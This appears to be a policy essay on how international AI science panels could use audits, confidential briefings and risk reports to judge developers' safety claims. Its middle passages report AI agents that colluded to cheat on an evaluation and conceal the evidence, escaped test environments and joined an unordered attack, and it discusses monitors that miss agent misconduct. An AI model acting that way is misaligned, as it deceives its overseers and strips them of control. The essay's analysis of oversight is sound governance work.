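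A panel can establish whether a practice works, though not whether a particular company follows it. For example, it could compare studies of the systems that monitor AI agents and estimate how much misconduct those systems miss. An auditor would still have to find out whether a company was using its monitor. There is little evidence for such comparisons so far. The UN panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from laws to company codes, and found that people rarely measure what effect these instruments have in the real world.

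Panels are most useful for assessing overall judgements. For example, Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk as "low" depends partly on how much a model's behaviour in tests reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. Every developer faces that question, and a panel can answer it for all of them or explain why it can't yet be answered. If the panel found that good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, a developer that relied on it would have to provide other evidence.

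A panel could also propose common capability thresholds. Developers now set their own, so "below the threshold" can mean different things at different companies. Scientists can define how to measure whether a model "significantly" helps a novice, but the acceptable amount of help depends on how much risk a society will accept. Neither group recommends policies, so governments would have to make that choice. The Montreal Protocol's technology panel already works to criteria that governments set.

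### Getting private evidence to a panel

Developers could brief a panel confidentially. Even a short briefing might stop the panel from publishing a claim that unreleased results contradict, such as that no model can do a certain task. But the developers would choose what to present, and the panel could not give readers the kind of traceable account of its evidence that the IPCC requires.

Confidentiality would also be hard to keep. A company that described its safeguards against biological misuse to the whole UN panel would be telling 40 people from 37 countries, and its own government might object. Briefing only a few members would limit that risk, but the rest would have to rely on their colleagues' accounts. At the least, a panel should publish a list of its briefings and say which findings they affected.

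A standing panel to review companies' risk reports would resemble the FDA's advisory committees. A dozen or so specialists would read the unpublished evidence, question the developer and an outside auditor, and vote on a question such as whether the evidence supports a rating of "low". Each member would publish their vote and the reason for it. This would show the public whether one evaluator's opinion was widely shared, which is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's staff, for example, disagreed about the evidence they saw at Anthropic in the autumn.

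The FDA can give its committees full data because a company cannot sell a drug without the agency's approval. An AI panel without that power behind it would need the developer's consent to get data, as outside evaluators do now. It would also need staff to prepare the evidence, since METR took two months to review one part of one risk report. Anthropic released at least four models between September and November, so a panel could not keep up with every system card, but it could review the periodic risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could try this by using its existing power to request an external review.

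Auditors could also pass their findings to a panel. This in effect happened in September, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on METR's investigation, disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and wider research. METR had read OpenAI's records of what the agents wrote to one another, and the panel could not demand those records itself. The panel related METR's findings to what other researchers had learned about training.

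Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's argument about how AI failures change as systems become more capable. A system that fails because it lacks knowledge or skill usually gets better as its abilities improve, but greater skill can make the problem worse if the system consistently pursues a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions. The panel's brief puts the Hugging Face agents in the second group because they worked together to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. METR's investigation covered one incident, so it could not establish this general point, but the panel needed METR's findings to apply the point to that incident.

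The panel was still relying on a single short investigation and on what the companies disclosed. According to its own brief, no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. To find patterns, a panel would need reports from many auditors in a common format. Suppose one developer's auditor reports 3 escapes from test environments and another's reports 12. If the first developer ran 100,000 agent sessions and the second ran 2 million, the rates are 30 and 6 per million, so the developer with fewer escapes has the higher escape rate. A panel would need the session totals as well as the escape counts to compare the two correctly.

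This arrangement needs fewer new institutions and procedures than a standing panel. A panel can tell auditors which tests are no longer informative and learn from them which published results do not hold up inside a company. The main weakness is redaction, since a panel that receives only an auditor's public report knows little more than any other reader. Contracts between developers and auditors could allow a few panel members to read the unredacted report.

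UN Secretary-General António Guterres has encouraged experts from AI developers and safety institutes to engage further with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. He also noted a call for governments to explore a new international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Governments can next discuss this proposal together at the UN dialogue in New York in May 2027, where the panel's findings are likely to feature, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*.

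### Whether experts disagree too much

AI researchers disagree about basic questions, including how to interpret the summer's incidents. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that people are still far from losing control of the technology. He also suspects that companies use such incidents to advertise how capable their systems are. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, takes a different view and points to the growing number of incidents.

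Thickstun's suspicion matters to any panel that relies on company disclosures. A company's admission usually deserves more trust than a boast, but it deserves less trust when it makes the product look powerful. In the Hugging Face case, METR had access to the agents' messages, so the panel did not have to rely on OpenAI's account alone.

A panel can still be useful despite this disagreement. Researchers can agree that about 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered and still disagree about what that implies for future systems. The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. Bengio and colleagues do this for employment, reporting that some economists expect new jobs to replace the lost ones while others expect large falls in employment and wages.

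Ressa said the UN panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific agreement before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Such a rule can exclude the unlikely disasters that matter most, as happened with the IPCC's sea-level projections. The September brief avoids the worst of this problem by discussing severe loss of control without estimating its probability or timing. Readers would learn more if the members gave private estimates and the panel published the range, even if it ran from 1% to 50%.

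### Whether the two groups are independent of each other

Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. He has warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer systems. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel.

The groups share sources as well as people. When the UN panel wrote that assurance depends on developers' goodwill, it cited the International AI Safety Report. The panel had mostly repeated that report's conclusion, just as the date for the Himalayan glaciers was repeated from an earlier source. A reader who finds the conclusion in both places might wrongly think that two panels reached it separately.

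Bengio could not dictate either text, because he shares responsibility for the UN panel's reports with Ressa and 38 other members, and the International AI Safety Report had dozens of writers and reviewers. Still, the overlap makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be, though it does not make a finding wrong. Choosing a different chair for one of them would help, as would having each commission its own review of the evidence on the most important questions.

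### Whether governments have too much influence

Governments voted on the UN panel's members and nominated the other report's advisers, so they could favour people whose views suited them. They have little influence after that. UN panel members serve in a personal capacity, and no government can edit their findings. Governments have much more power over the IPCC's text, yet its main conclusions have stood up well.

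American opposition to the panel is a more practical problem. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Companies there and in China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Companies whose government voted against the panel therefore hold most of the key evidence. They can still cooperate with the panel voluntarily, as some do with the International AI Safety Report, but the panel is unlikely to get a legal right to their records while the United States opposes it.
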